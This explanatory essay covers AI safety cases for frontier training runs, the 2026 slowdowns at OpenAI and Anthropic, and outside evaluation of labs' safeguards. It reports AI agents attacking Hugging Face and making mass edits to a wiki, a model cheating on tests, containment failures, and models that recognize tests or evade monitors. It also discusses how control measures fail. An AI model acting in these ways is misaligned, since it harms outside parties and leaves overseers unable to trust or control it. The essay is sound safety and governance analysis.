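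An inability argument doesn't depend on the model's intentions, because a model that cannot break into a bank is no threat to the bank even if it wants to be. But the argument works only while the model lacks the ability, and labs carry out large RL runs to make models more capable. A lab planning a run to improve a model's programming can hardly assume that its hacking will stay weak. This argument was especially hard for OpenAI to make after its early findings about Astra.

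**Safeguards would prevent harm.** In this argument, which researchers usually call a control argument, the developer assumes that the model might try to do damage and argues that monitoring and containment would stop it. In 2025, AISI researchers and others sketched such a case for an imaginary AI agent working inside an AI company. The evidence comes from exercises in which a team deliberately builds models that try to steal data, and the developer measures how well the safeguards stop them.

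Control arguments suit a safety case written before training because the lab can test its safeguards before the new model exists. But these arguments depend on the testing team's skill. If the new model is better at finding weaknesses than the team was, the test results will make the safeguards look stronger than they are.

**The model can be trusted.** The developer accepts that the model could do harm but argues that it won't. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes the evidence the company collects for this purpose: fixed tests of known problems, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing, in which investigators try to draw out bad behavior. OpenAI acknowledges that each method has limits.

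One limit of testing is that a model may recognize a test. Researchers at OpenAI found that as RL training went on, o3 and later models reasoned more about how a scenario was graded or supervised, which the researchers call "metagaming". This is not harmful in itself, and a model may also do it outside tests. But if a model behaves well because it thinks somebody is checking, its test results are poor evidence of how it will behave when it thinks nobody is.

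A lab will usually need more than one of these arguments. Anthropic's 2025 policy, for instance, required "an affirmative case" that identified the most pressing risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. Anthropic could have met that requirement with evidence about the model's behavior, the safeguards around it, or both.

### What safety engineers think is missing

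Early work on AI safety cases focused on making the idea useful to companies and governments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) urged governments to encourage labs to write and share safety cases, and to consider using them to judge compliance with future regulation. Hilton, Buhl and colleagues argued in *Safety Cases* that these cases can help show decision-makers that an AI system is safe, and listed open questions about how to write them.

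Feakins and colleagues think that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but leave out much of the method. In their view, most of the literature on AI safety cases is about deployment. The developer finishes a model, finds nothing seriously wrong with it, and calls it safe. An aerospace engineer would also have to explain how choices during development made the system safe. Altman made much the same complaint about the labs' safety frameworks.

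They also object to dividing a case by stage, because a problem that begins in pretraining may become visible only during RL. Hilton and colleagues had discussed a separate "pretraining safety case", and OpenAI's plan to document each RL run could have the same flaw. A lab could avoid this by keeping one case for the whole life of a model and revising it before every run. It could still decide on each run separately, while taking the model's earlier training into account.

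*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes how to use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering, to find dangers that arise between the parts of a system. The analyst lists the actions that keep the system under control, then asks how each could lead to harm if somebody took it at the wrong time, took it when they shouldn't have, or didn't take it at all. One such action is stopping a training run. A monitor may detect every dangerous act in testing, and an engineer may always stop the run when told to, but the system fails if the alert arrives at 3 a.m. and nobody is on duty. Testing the monitor and the engineer separately would not reveal this problem. The paper also describes how to turn the results into the structured argument that a safety case needs.

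Long doubts that better engineering will be enough. He argues that anyone who tries to apply these methods to a highly capable AI system soon runs into unsolved scientific problems about how intelligent agents work. Engineers can measure how often a valve sticks and use physics to explain why, but nobody has a comparable theory of when a model will pursue an objective its developers did not intend.

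### OpenAI's September 28 guidelines

OpenAI published its own guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, on September 28, two weeks after Altman's post. OpenAI proposes that labs should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier RL run, ideally good enough to count as a safety case. For now, it treats safety cases as "an aspirational north star". It doubts that AI developers can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behavior emerges at each level of capability.

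This admission qualifies Altman's statement that OpenAI already prepares safety cases. Under its own stricter definition, the company was writing something that was not yet a safety case but might become one. The guidelines improve on his post in another respect, because they apply to any frontier RL run, however much capability the lab expects it to add. But OpenAI still has to decide which runs count as frontier.

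Chinese news sites covered the guidelines in detail. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜 (Bu Shuqing) for the financial site Wallstreetcn, describes all three parts. *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), from the technology site IT之家, concentrates on the managers' duties. Both report that OpenAI had begun applying the recommendations and expected to revise them.

A safety case should cover three layers of technical safeguards, one of which is alignment training. Staff and automated tools review the training data and adjust the graders that score the model's work. AI agents look for flawed exercises in which a model could earn a high score by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. These exercises are fixed because a model rewarded for cheating may learn to cheat more widely. OpenAI also wants teams to track metagaming.

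The next layer is containment, which means restricting what a model can reach. OpenAI wants several barriers around the model and the research computers, and teams that continually attack those barriers to find weaknesses. It also wants labs to keep records that nobody can alter of what models do in training, testing and internal use.

The last layer is monitoring. OpenAI wants monitors with high recall, meaning that they catch nearly all misbehavior of known kinds. It also wants a deadline for responding to each serious alert. If nobody acknowledges the alert in time, the training run should pause automatically. This is a sensible default because the run can't continue while a serious alert is ignored. But the protection is only partial, since a person can acknowledge an alert in seconds without understanding it.

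These layers support arguments that safeguards would prevent harm and that the model can be trusted. They do little to show that the model is unable to cause harm, which fits OpenAI's belief that its models were approaching critical cyber capabilities. High recall for known misbehavior doesn't prove that the safeguards will work, because a more capable model may misbehave in a way that nobody has included in the monitor's tests.

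Under the operational guidelines, once the safety case is finished, someone who didn't write it looks for flaws in the argument, independently estimates the risk, and puts both in a dissent report. The training team has to respond. The case then goes to several senior leaders, including the head or vice president of the research department, the head of safety and the chief scientist. According to 卜, each of them can veto the run alone.

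An individual veto is much stronger than a vote because an unconvinced head of safety can stop the run without persuading two colleagues who want it to go ahead. But the reviewers are not all independent. IT之家 reports that the leaders of a run, such as the research head or vice president, are also answerable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and that this should count in their performance reviews. One of the reviewers may therefore be responsible for the case they are judging, and have reason to want both a good case and the run to go ahead.

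The dissent report resembles a "risk case", an argument that a system is too dangerous. Clymer and colleagues recommended reviewing a risk case alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that safety authorities, including Britain's Ministry of Defence, examined and rejected risk cases, and that their inventors had meant them to replace safety cases. That history is a good reason not to rely on a risk case alone, but it is a weaker objection to OpenAI's arrangement, in which the dissent accompanies the main case and the main case's writers must answer it.

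OpenAI would also open the documents to internal oversight bodies, such as its Safety and Security Committee, and give auditors enough access to verify them. If somebody discovers a problem that could invalidate a case, such as a new security flaw, the lab should immediately begin a prepared procedure for pausing every run that depends on that case. This is the closest the guidelines come to the nuclear practice of revising a case whenever the facts change.

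When a model seriously misbehaves, researchers should find out how training produced the behavior. They might use ablation, which means removing one part of the training and checking whether the behavior disappears. They might also resample, running the model repeatedly from the same point to see how often it does the same thing. Either method can help distinguish a rare accident from a learned tendency.

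IT之家 reports that the lab should also be able to trace where else it used a misaligned model. Labs use models to write training data and to score other models' work. One misaligned model can therefore affect several later ones, and stopping it would not repair them.

During an investigation, staff should receive regular updates and be able to request the original records. OpenAI wants labs to notify affected outsiders as soon as possible, and to publish their findings and the changes they have made once the investigation ends. A long investigation could therefore delay what the public learns, even though the outsiders affected would already know.

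### Estimating the risk of a run

"Acceptably safe" is easier to judge if the authors say how much risk they expect. Suppose they estimate a 2% chance that the model will attempt a serious unauthorized act during the run, a 10% chance that the safeguards will miss it, and a 5% chance that a missed act will do grave harm. The numbers are invented, but the method is common in engineering:

0.02 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

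The middle number depends heavily on how the safeguards fail. Suppose the lab has three of them, and each on its own misses 46% of serious acts. If their failures are unrelated, all three will miss the same act only about 10% of the time, because 0.46 × 0.46 × 0.46 is roughly 0.10. But they may share a weakness. Three monitors built from the same AI model, for example, may all overlook the same kinds of behavior. If every act that one misses is an act that all of them miss, three safeguards are no better than one, and together they miss nearly half. Rounding up to 50% gives:

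0.02 × 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000

The risk is five times as high, although each safeguard performs just as well in its own test. A lab that refuses any run with a risk above 1 in 5,000 would approve this run on the first calculation but refuse it on the second. Over 20 such runs, the chance of grave harm grows to about 1 in 500 if the safeguards fail independently and about 1 in 100 if they share the weakness.

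A lab would struggle to justify any of the three inputs. It would need 29 realistic trials without a miss to be 95% confident that safeguards miss fewer than 10% of serious acts. That is feasible if the trials resemble what the new model would really do. The lab would need 149 comparable runs without a serious attempt to be equally confident that fewer than 2% of runs involve one. No lab has that many, and comparable runs are scarce because each major run produces a more capable model than the last.

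The 5% figure is the hardest of the three to support. To support it in the same way, the lab would need 59 serious acts that escaped the safeguards, none of which did grave harm. Nobody should want to collect that evidence, so the authors have to reason from a few incidents and imagined scenarios, and two careful people's estimates could easily differ by a factor of ten.

Evidence also goes out of date. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that newer models are becoming harder to monitor, so a miss rate measured on an older model may understate the rate for its successor.

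Westover (2026), who writes for the AI Futures Project, concludes in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that there is no mature science of AI risk assessment. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. The invented calculation partly supports this, since a lab that published "1 in 10,000" as a finding would be claiming knowledge it did not have.

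The exercise is still useful because it shows which assumption the conclusion depends on. In this example, the lab should spend its next week testing whether the safeguards share a weakness. It should also give reviewers a range instead of a single number, and explain the reason for each end.

### How safety cases fail

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in mid-air, and all 14 people aboard died. Its manufacturer had recently prepared a safety case for it. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful case would have revealed the danger. The people involved had treated the case as paperwork because they assumed that an aircraft that had flown for 30 years was safe.

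Safety engineers call this "paper safety". Westover expects something similar at AI labs, where the evidence is more ambiguous and the pressure to continue is intense. On this view, companies would carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Feakins and colleagues discuss, similarly worries that writing a safety case encourages bad reasoning, since people who must argue for safety will tend to find an argument. He thinks developers would do better to concentrate on collecting evidence.

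A reader can first check the dates to see whether the safety case informed the decision to start the run. If a lab approved a run on Monday and carried out the main safety tests on Thursday, the tests did not inform the decision. The problem is more likely to be less obvious. For example, a lab may have reserved the computing power and announced the model's launch before anyone began writing the safety case, so that refusing to approve the run would be very expensive. Evidence gathered at that point may still be sound, but the reader should ask whether any result would have changed the plan.

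Readers should be equally suspicious of assumptions. The Nimrod's long service was some evidence of safety, but nobody used it to test whether fuel could reach a hot surface. A lab might similarly assume that a model that has behaved well for months will keep doing so after more training. A good safety case describes a test that could have proved each important assumption wrong, and gives the result. If a lab assumes that its safeguards don't share a weakness, its safety case should include an experiment in which somebody tried to defeat them all at once.

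It also matters who reviews the safety case. People who have spent months preparing a run want it to go ahead, and they may no longer notice their own assumptions. OpenAI's dissent report should help if the dissenter has enough time and access and is not punished for being persuasive. The company's executives are a weaker check because they work for a business that gains from the run. Outside reviewers have less to lose by refusing to approve it.

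Westover also argues that safety cases can come too late even when labs write them honestly. In the plan Westover criticizes, a lab keeps going until it is close to danger, stopping only when it cannot show that *deploying* a model is safe. OpenAI's guidelines partly answer this objection because they apply to training, but thieves could still steal the methods behind a model before the lab reached a run it considered dangerous. A lab could include theft in its safety case, and a reader should check whether it did.

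Finally, a reader should check that the lab wrote down, before seeing the results, what would make it refuse the run, such as a risk above a certain level or any drill in which all the safeguards fail. Otherwise the lab can explain away each bad result as it arrives. OpenAI's guidelines, as 卜 describes them, give several executives the power to refuse and halt a run when staff miss an important alert, but set no level of risk at which an executive must refuse. Outsiders would struggle to make any of these checks, because the promise of public disclosure covers investigations of incidents, while the safety cases go to internal overseers and auditors.

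## Slowing development without halting it

If reviewers find a safety case unconvincing, the lab has to hold something back. Altman wrote that this doesn't have to mean stopping development. Between August and early December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic tried or proposed four ways to slow down, which the table lists from narrowest to widest.

| Way to slow | Example | Trigger | Who decides | What ends it |
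|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay one run | OpenAI puts its largest planned RL run on hold | Too little evidence that the model will be aligned | The lab | The lab judges the evidence good enough |
| Pause a class of work | OpenAI stops RL training on its latest models meant for release | A security incident or an alarming test result | The lab | The lab finishes strengthening its safeguards |
| Delay using a new model for AI research | Anthropic waits 14 days | The lab finishes training a model that advances the frontier | The lab, or an agency if the wait becomes law | The date |
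| Cap capability across the industry | Altman and Brockman propose shared limits | Models approach an agreed level | Undecided | Labs show that their safeguards are adequate, and the cap rises |

Nobody has yet tried an industry-wide cap. In the other cases, the lab that chose to slow down also chose when to resume.

### What OpenAI paused in August

One of OpenAI's two reasons to slow down that summer was the July incident in which its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI immediately paused research computing jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon allowed code to run again under tighter restrictions, and staff then reviewed the halted jobs one at a time to decide which could safely resume.

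The other reason was early evidence that Astra might be at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI announced this evidence on August 7. Given only a general goal, a model at that level can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the Preparedness Framework required the company to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI also paused internal activities that did not meet its stricter security requirements.

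On August 18, OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped RL training for two weeks on its latest models meant for release while staff attacked and strengthened the research systems and extended the monitoring. Its largest planned frontier RL run was still on hold, with no start date, while it carried out smaller runs first to gather more evidence of alignment. Many Astra jobs were also waiting to move to more secure systems, and safety and alignment research had priority. That priority matters because delaying safety research wastes some of the time a pause gains.

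OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that further tests led the company to conclude that the model did meet the Critical threshold, and that it delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its protections. The delay ended when OpenAI decided that it had done enough. By September 8, Fortune (2026) was reporting that the release had begun a few days earlier.

About four weeks passed between the first warning and the release of the first model OpenAI had rated Critical. The safeguards may have been nearly ready in August, or the company may have been in a hurry. Outsiders cannot easily tell which, because OpenAI set the requirement, did the work and judged the result.

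The August measures are an actual example of OpenAI slowing down, which Altman's post lacks. Lehane probably had them in mind when he wrote "as we have done before". But OpenAI was reacting to an attack and a test result, so the measures don't show that a weak safety case would have stopped a run. In September OpenAI again paused the training and testing of its most capable models after another containment failure, and it resumed on October 1.

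### What slowing costs

The cost of a pause depends on how long the work would have taken anyway. Suppose a lab takes six months, or 26 weeks, to develop each new model. A two-week pause then costs it about 8% of the cycle:

2 / 26 = 0.077

The real delay could be shorter than in this illustration, since OpenAI's researchers had other work to do while RL training stopped, or longer, because engineers had to rebuild the research systems. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure.

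Monitoring costs computing power. OpenAI estimated that it adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored. Inference means running a model to produce output, and an RL run involves a great deal of it, because the model has to attempt each task before the software can score the attempt. The rest of the compute goes mostly into adjusting the model. If 60% of a run's compute is monitored inference, the whole run needs 12% more:

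0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12

On the same computers, a ten-week run would take 11.2 weeks, or about eight days longer. The 60% is hypothetical, and OpenAI warned that the 20% varies substantially between kinds of work. At 30% overhead, the run would need 18% more compute.

Unlike a one-time pause, monitoring slows every run. With four ten-week runs a year, monitoring in the example adds nearly five weeks, more than twice the length of the two-week pause. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had promised not to bill customers for the extra compute. The company therefore has an ongoing reason to cut the cost of monitoring, which is dangerous if it does so by monitoring less thoroughly rather than more efficiently.

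OpenAI has a way to slow down quickly and on a small scale. When its monitors find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. If those teams cannot show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI used to monitor only the work it thought riskiest, but for models at least as capable as one called Sol, it now requires monitoring for all RL training and tests that involve tools.

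### Anthropic's two delays

When OpenAI described its pauses in August, Anthropic said it had no need to slow down. On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for legislation and announced what Anthropic would do in the meantime, including two delays.

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. No particular incident prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects such as alignment. Customers could keep using the current Claude models.

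The other delay is a 14-day wait after Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier of capabilities. During that time, Anthropic will not use the model in research aimed at making future models more capable. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, quotes Amodei's explanation that even a short wait prevents "the tightest version" of recursive self-improvement, in which a new model immediately starts improving the next one. The wait also gives researchers time to study the new model before it influences its successor.

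Amodei called the rule an experiment and thought the wait could become longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). He proposed that a law start with a minimum of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could increase substantially.

A fixed wait slows fast development more than slow development. Suppose a lab needs 100 days to produce each new model and uses that model to build the next. A 14-day wait would stretch the cycle to 114 days, or less in practice, because the lab can keep using the previous model during the wait. If AI later shortened the work to seven days, the same wait would stretch the cycle to 21 days and cut the speed by two-thirds. Even if the work took no time, the lab could complete at most 26 cycles a year with a 14-day wait, six with a 60-day wait, and four with a 90-day wait.

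The rule is thus a precaution against a runaway process that has not yet begun. It is also simple, since anyone with access to Anthropic's records could check the dates. Two parts are harder to check, because somebody has to decide which models "advance the frontier" and separate research that makes models more capable from research that makes them safer, when the same work may do both. The wait also ends after 14 days whatever the researchers have found, unless Anthropic extends it.

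Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated the effects with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. If Anthropic's 14-day wait applied throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, AI would fully automate AI research about two weeks later and become able to do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide ranges. The estimate for the longer wait also assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous.

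The six-week delay to pretraining did much worse in the same exercise, holding back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. A small effect is to be expected, because researchers keep improving their methods while the run waits, so it starts later but produces a better model. The kind of work a lab pauses can therefore matter more than the length of the pause.

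However, Lifland's figures measure only how much later the capabilities arrive. Amodei wanted the six weeks for security and alignment. If the extra staff make real progress on those, the delay will have been useful even if a dangerous capability arrives almost as soon as it would have without the delay.

### A limit on how far AI may exceed people

Delays like these slow AI's improvement, but they don't limit how capable it eventually becomes. By October, OpenAI was considering limits on capability as well. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reported that Altman had explained to employees three proposals under discussion in the industry. The article, subtitled "How Smart Is Too Smart?", predicted that OpenAI would soon find pacing difficult, and getting every frontier lab to agree on a method even harder.

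On November 30, a few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and Brockman gave a partial answer in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, becomes relative to us. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and human abilities grow. They also proposed that labs should have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

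This goes further than Altman's September post, in which he wanted safety techniques to stay ahead of capabilities. He and Brockman now argue for a limit even on perfectly aligned AI, because something "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". If a model did exactly what people asked, they could still lose the ability to judge whether they had asked for the right thing.

Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as the yardstick. It measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, and OpenAI calls it its "closest approximation of model IQ". According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. She notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs respect it, or what would happen to a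 lab that broke it. They wrote that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary with the same title as the post, Downes (2026) called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is too harsh on the idea, because limits that change with the evidence can still restrain people in the meantime, as speed limits and drug approvals do. But it fairly describes the proposal as it stood in November, which set no numerical limit that a lab could break.

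The proposal also depends more on other people than Altman's September message did. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mocked him for wishing that somebody would do something about AI's progress while he ran one of the largest labs. Altman could reasonably reply that a lab that capped only its own models might fall behind. Still, OpenAI could have published the limit it would accept if others did the same. Pachocki's version, from the week before, was more practical in this respect. As Kaplan describes it, each lab could adopt the common limits on its own and commit not to cross one until it could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough.

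Reece thought the two November 30 posts differed over whether to focus on how fast AI advances, which worried Amodei more, or on how much smarter than us it should be allowed to get. Limits on speed and on intelligence would work together. A lab that observed a 14-day wait for years could still end up with a system nobody understands, and a cap on intelligence alone wouldn't stop a lab from racing to the limit and leaving people little time to prepare for the next decision.

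### Whether perplexity can serve as the yardstick

Perplexity has advantages for this purpose. It gives a single number, and Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers pretraining loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A lab could use it to estimate whether a planned model would cross a limit before spending months training it. A pseudonymous METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz was unsure perplexity was the right measure but thought it much better than limiting computing power alone. Labs keep finding ways to get more from the same compute, so a cap on compute would gradually allow more capable models.

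Perplexity is also somewhat connected to how well models can be monitored. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found evidence for Pachocki's remark in September that better pretraining helps models reason without writing anything down. That supports using perplexity for a first threshold that depends on monitoring.

But the same study found influences that perplexity would not capture. Some changes to a model's architecture improved its unwritten reasoning too. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase a model's control over what its written reasoning contained. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect stand-ins for how easily people can monitor a model.

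Kaplan replied to OpenAI on December 4. He welcomed the idea of shared measures for pacing but saw three problems with basing a limit on loss.

The first is the one already familiar from GPT-4o and o3, that loss leaves out whatever a model gains from RL. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index. Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models include GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss than o3 and yet a lower score:

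| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A cap at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o1 and o3, which were both more capable. The cap would have limited the base model that RL builds on, but not the finished model. It would still have had some effect, because a model that combined GPT-4.5's pretraining with o3's RL would presumably have been stronger than any of these models.

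Ivanov estimated that about half of progress comes without a change in loss, but is not sure that this applies to the leading labs. If the estimate is right, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Labs under a cap could improve only RL and the computing power a model uses when it answers, and they would probably put far more effort into both.

Kaplan's second objection is that labs could manipulate the number by changing the training recipe or the format of the test. Because each lab uses its own test text, he thinks outsiders can compare only the slopes of two companies' curves. An independent body could probably solve this problem by testing every lab's models on a secret collection of text, although the labs would have to let it test their unfinished models.

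The third and most serious objection is that a cap on pretraining would push labs towards RL, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. OpenAI's own study partly supports him, since RL was one of the things that could help a model control its written reasoning. A rule meant to keep models easy to monitor might therefore encourage training that makes monitoring less reliable.

Kaplan would instead combine measures of a model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed some measures for the public to follow: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These measures track the dangers more closely than perplexity does, but they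 are harder to define, and a lab can measure a model's ability to evade monitoring only after training it.

The two companies disagree less than they seem to. Pachocki had asked for limits based on loss "and other measurements", and Kaplan offered to work on a common standard. A sensible compromise would use loss to predict which training runs need special scrutiny, and tests of the partly trained model to decide whether each run may continue.

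### Where pacing becomes stopping

Altman and Amodei both distinguish pacing development from stopping it. OpenAI's pacing in August consisted largely of stopping some of its work. For two weeks, the company did no RL training on its latest models meant for release. This was still pacing in the ordinary sense, because other research continued and OpenAI expected to resume the training.

The condition for resuming therefore matters more than whether a lab calls the stop a pause. If a lab promises to restart a run once its monitors catch 95% of the serious violations in a drill, its engineers can work towards that figure and may reach it in a month. A lab that promises to restart only when it can prove that the model will never attempt a violation may never restart, though it could also say that it had only paused.

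For the most capable models, the labs' own conditions may be of the second sort. Westover thinks nobody knows how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. If that is right, and labs apply Altman and Brockman's second principle honestly, a threshold could stay in place for years. Altman and Brockman seem to accept this, since they wrote that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control. Amodei called stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI cannot be built safely. So pacing could become an indefinite halt if the safeguards never become good enough. Neither Altman nor Amodei has said what evidence would persuade him that this had happened.

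### The case for a halt

Some critics think the labs already have that evidence. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After Amodei's September essay, Häggström wrote that slowing to 50 km/h would not avert the danger: "You need to stop the car!" After seeing the 14-day rule, he decided that 85 km/h would have been more accurate than 50. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that once recursive self-improvement takes off, Claude will need another six generations to reach the level he fears. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days.

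The comparison is persuasive about the length of the wait, but it leaves out anything the driver might learn about the canyon by moving. Amodei argued in September that researchers learn a great deal about alignment from more capable models. If so, a complete stop would also hold back alignment research, though existing models would probably give researchers enough to study for quite some time.

Lifland thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level will take many years of slowdown, not one or two, and that the American lead over China is much too short to allow this without an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that America is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as the competition allowed. Mowshowitz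 (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, similarly finds Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate" and doubts that careful management can make the risks of superintelligence acceptable.

The usual reply is that a halt would not work. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that superintelligence would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" to stop, because the benefits are so large, the cost of building it falls every year, and more and more groups are trying. They added that stopping it would require something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail. This objection is strong against a permanent worldwide ban but weaker against Lifland's proposed pause, which would begin with a few American companies whose enormous data centers are difficult to hide.

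Amodei replies that a halt would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Lifland has partly answered this by including a fallback in his plan, but a long pause followed by failed talks would use up some of America's lead. The two sides are guessing how many years alignment will take and whether China would negotiate. Someone who expects alignment to take one or two years can reasonably prefer pacing, while 14 days, or even 90, will seem almost irrelevant to someone who expects it to take ten years.

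### The case against slowing at all

Others object that even modest delays do too much harm. Their best argument is that if AI does speed up medicine, a slowdown of a few months will mean that some patients miss a treatment they could otherwise have had. Amodei wrote in September that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

That harm is real, but the measures adopted so far are unlikely to make it large. They delay the next generation of models, but doctors and scientists can keep using the current one. A serious accident could also set back medical research, perhaps for much longer than a two-week pause would. The argument is much stronger against a halt of many years, and people who propose one have to accept that they may be trading some lives now for a lower risk of catastrophe later.

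Companies, by contrast, worry that a cautious lab will lose to a careless one. In their November post, Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI's September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", and argued that labs need shared rules so that the cautious ones aren't left behind. They also credited competition with helping to prevent a concentration of power. If only the careful labs slow down, power may concentrate with whoever cares least about safety.

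Evidence from 2026 suggests that labs can delay releases briefly without serious commercial harm. OpenAI paused in August and still released Astra within a few weeks. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced his delays. One morning's trading proves little, but investors did not treat a six-week delay as a disaster.

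The recent speed of progress also makes a slowdown easier to accept. METR estimated in the autumn that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as a year before. A lab in that position could lose a fifth of its speed to pauses and monitoring and still advance 60% faster than it had a year earlier. These figures support Amodei's statement in September that "Progress will still seem fast."

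## Letting outside evaluators check the safeguards

When OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down in 2026, each company decided for itself when to carry on, and the public had to rely on what the companies chose to disclose. A lab's own report can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose a lab runs 20 drills against its monitors, and the monitors fail in three. If the report describes only ten of the successful drills, readers will probably conclude that the monitors never fail.

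Labs do not always disclose everything. After OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack in July, researchers found that the company had left out an earlier episode in which its agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German programming wiki (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*).

A lab can overlook weaknesses in its own work even if it hides nothing. METR sent an employee to Anthropic for three weeks to attack some of the systems that monitor the company's AI agents, and in March 2026 it reported several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported that it and an employee of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had found a number of new vulnerabilities in a similar exercise at OpenAI.

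### From testing a model to working inside the lab

Outside checking can go to three depths, depending on how much an evaluator can investigate without asking the lab.

The shallowest kind of outside check is to test a finished model around the time of its release. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol this way in June 2026. OpenAI provided the final version, a version without the usual guardrails, and access to the model's raw written reasoning. METR caught Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. It could not settle on a reliable time horizon for Sol because the result depended heavily on how it treated the cheating. Tests of a finished model can therefore reveal misbehavior, but METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post.

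In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, gives three reasons why such tests are not enough: they come too late for dangers that arise while a lab is using a model internally, a model may recognize that it is being tested, and the tests show little about the lab's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use. Apollo adds that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

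An evaluator can learn more by auditing the lab's documents. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR read a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of another report. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions. This let METR judge reasoning the public could not see, but METR was still responding to the case Anthropic had chosen to make.

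METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) combined the two methods. The participating companies let METR test their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI. They also approved what non-public information METR could disclose about them.

An embedded evaluator, who has an employee's access to the lab, can follow a lead. If they find a mention of an unresolved alert in a training record, they can look up the alert, read what the staff wrote about it, and question the engineer who was on duty. Someone auditing documents from outside would first have to learn that the alert existed.

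### The comparison with bank supervisors

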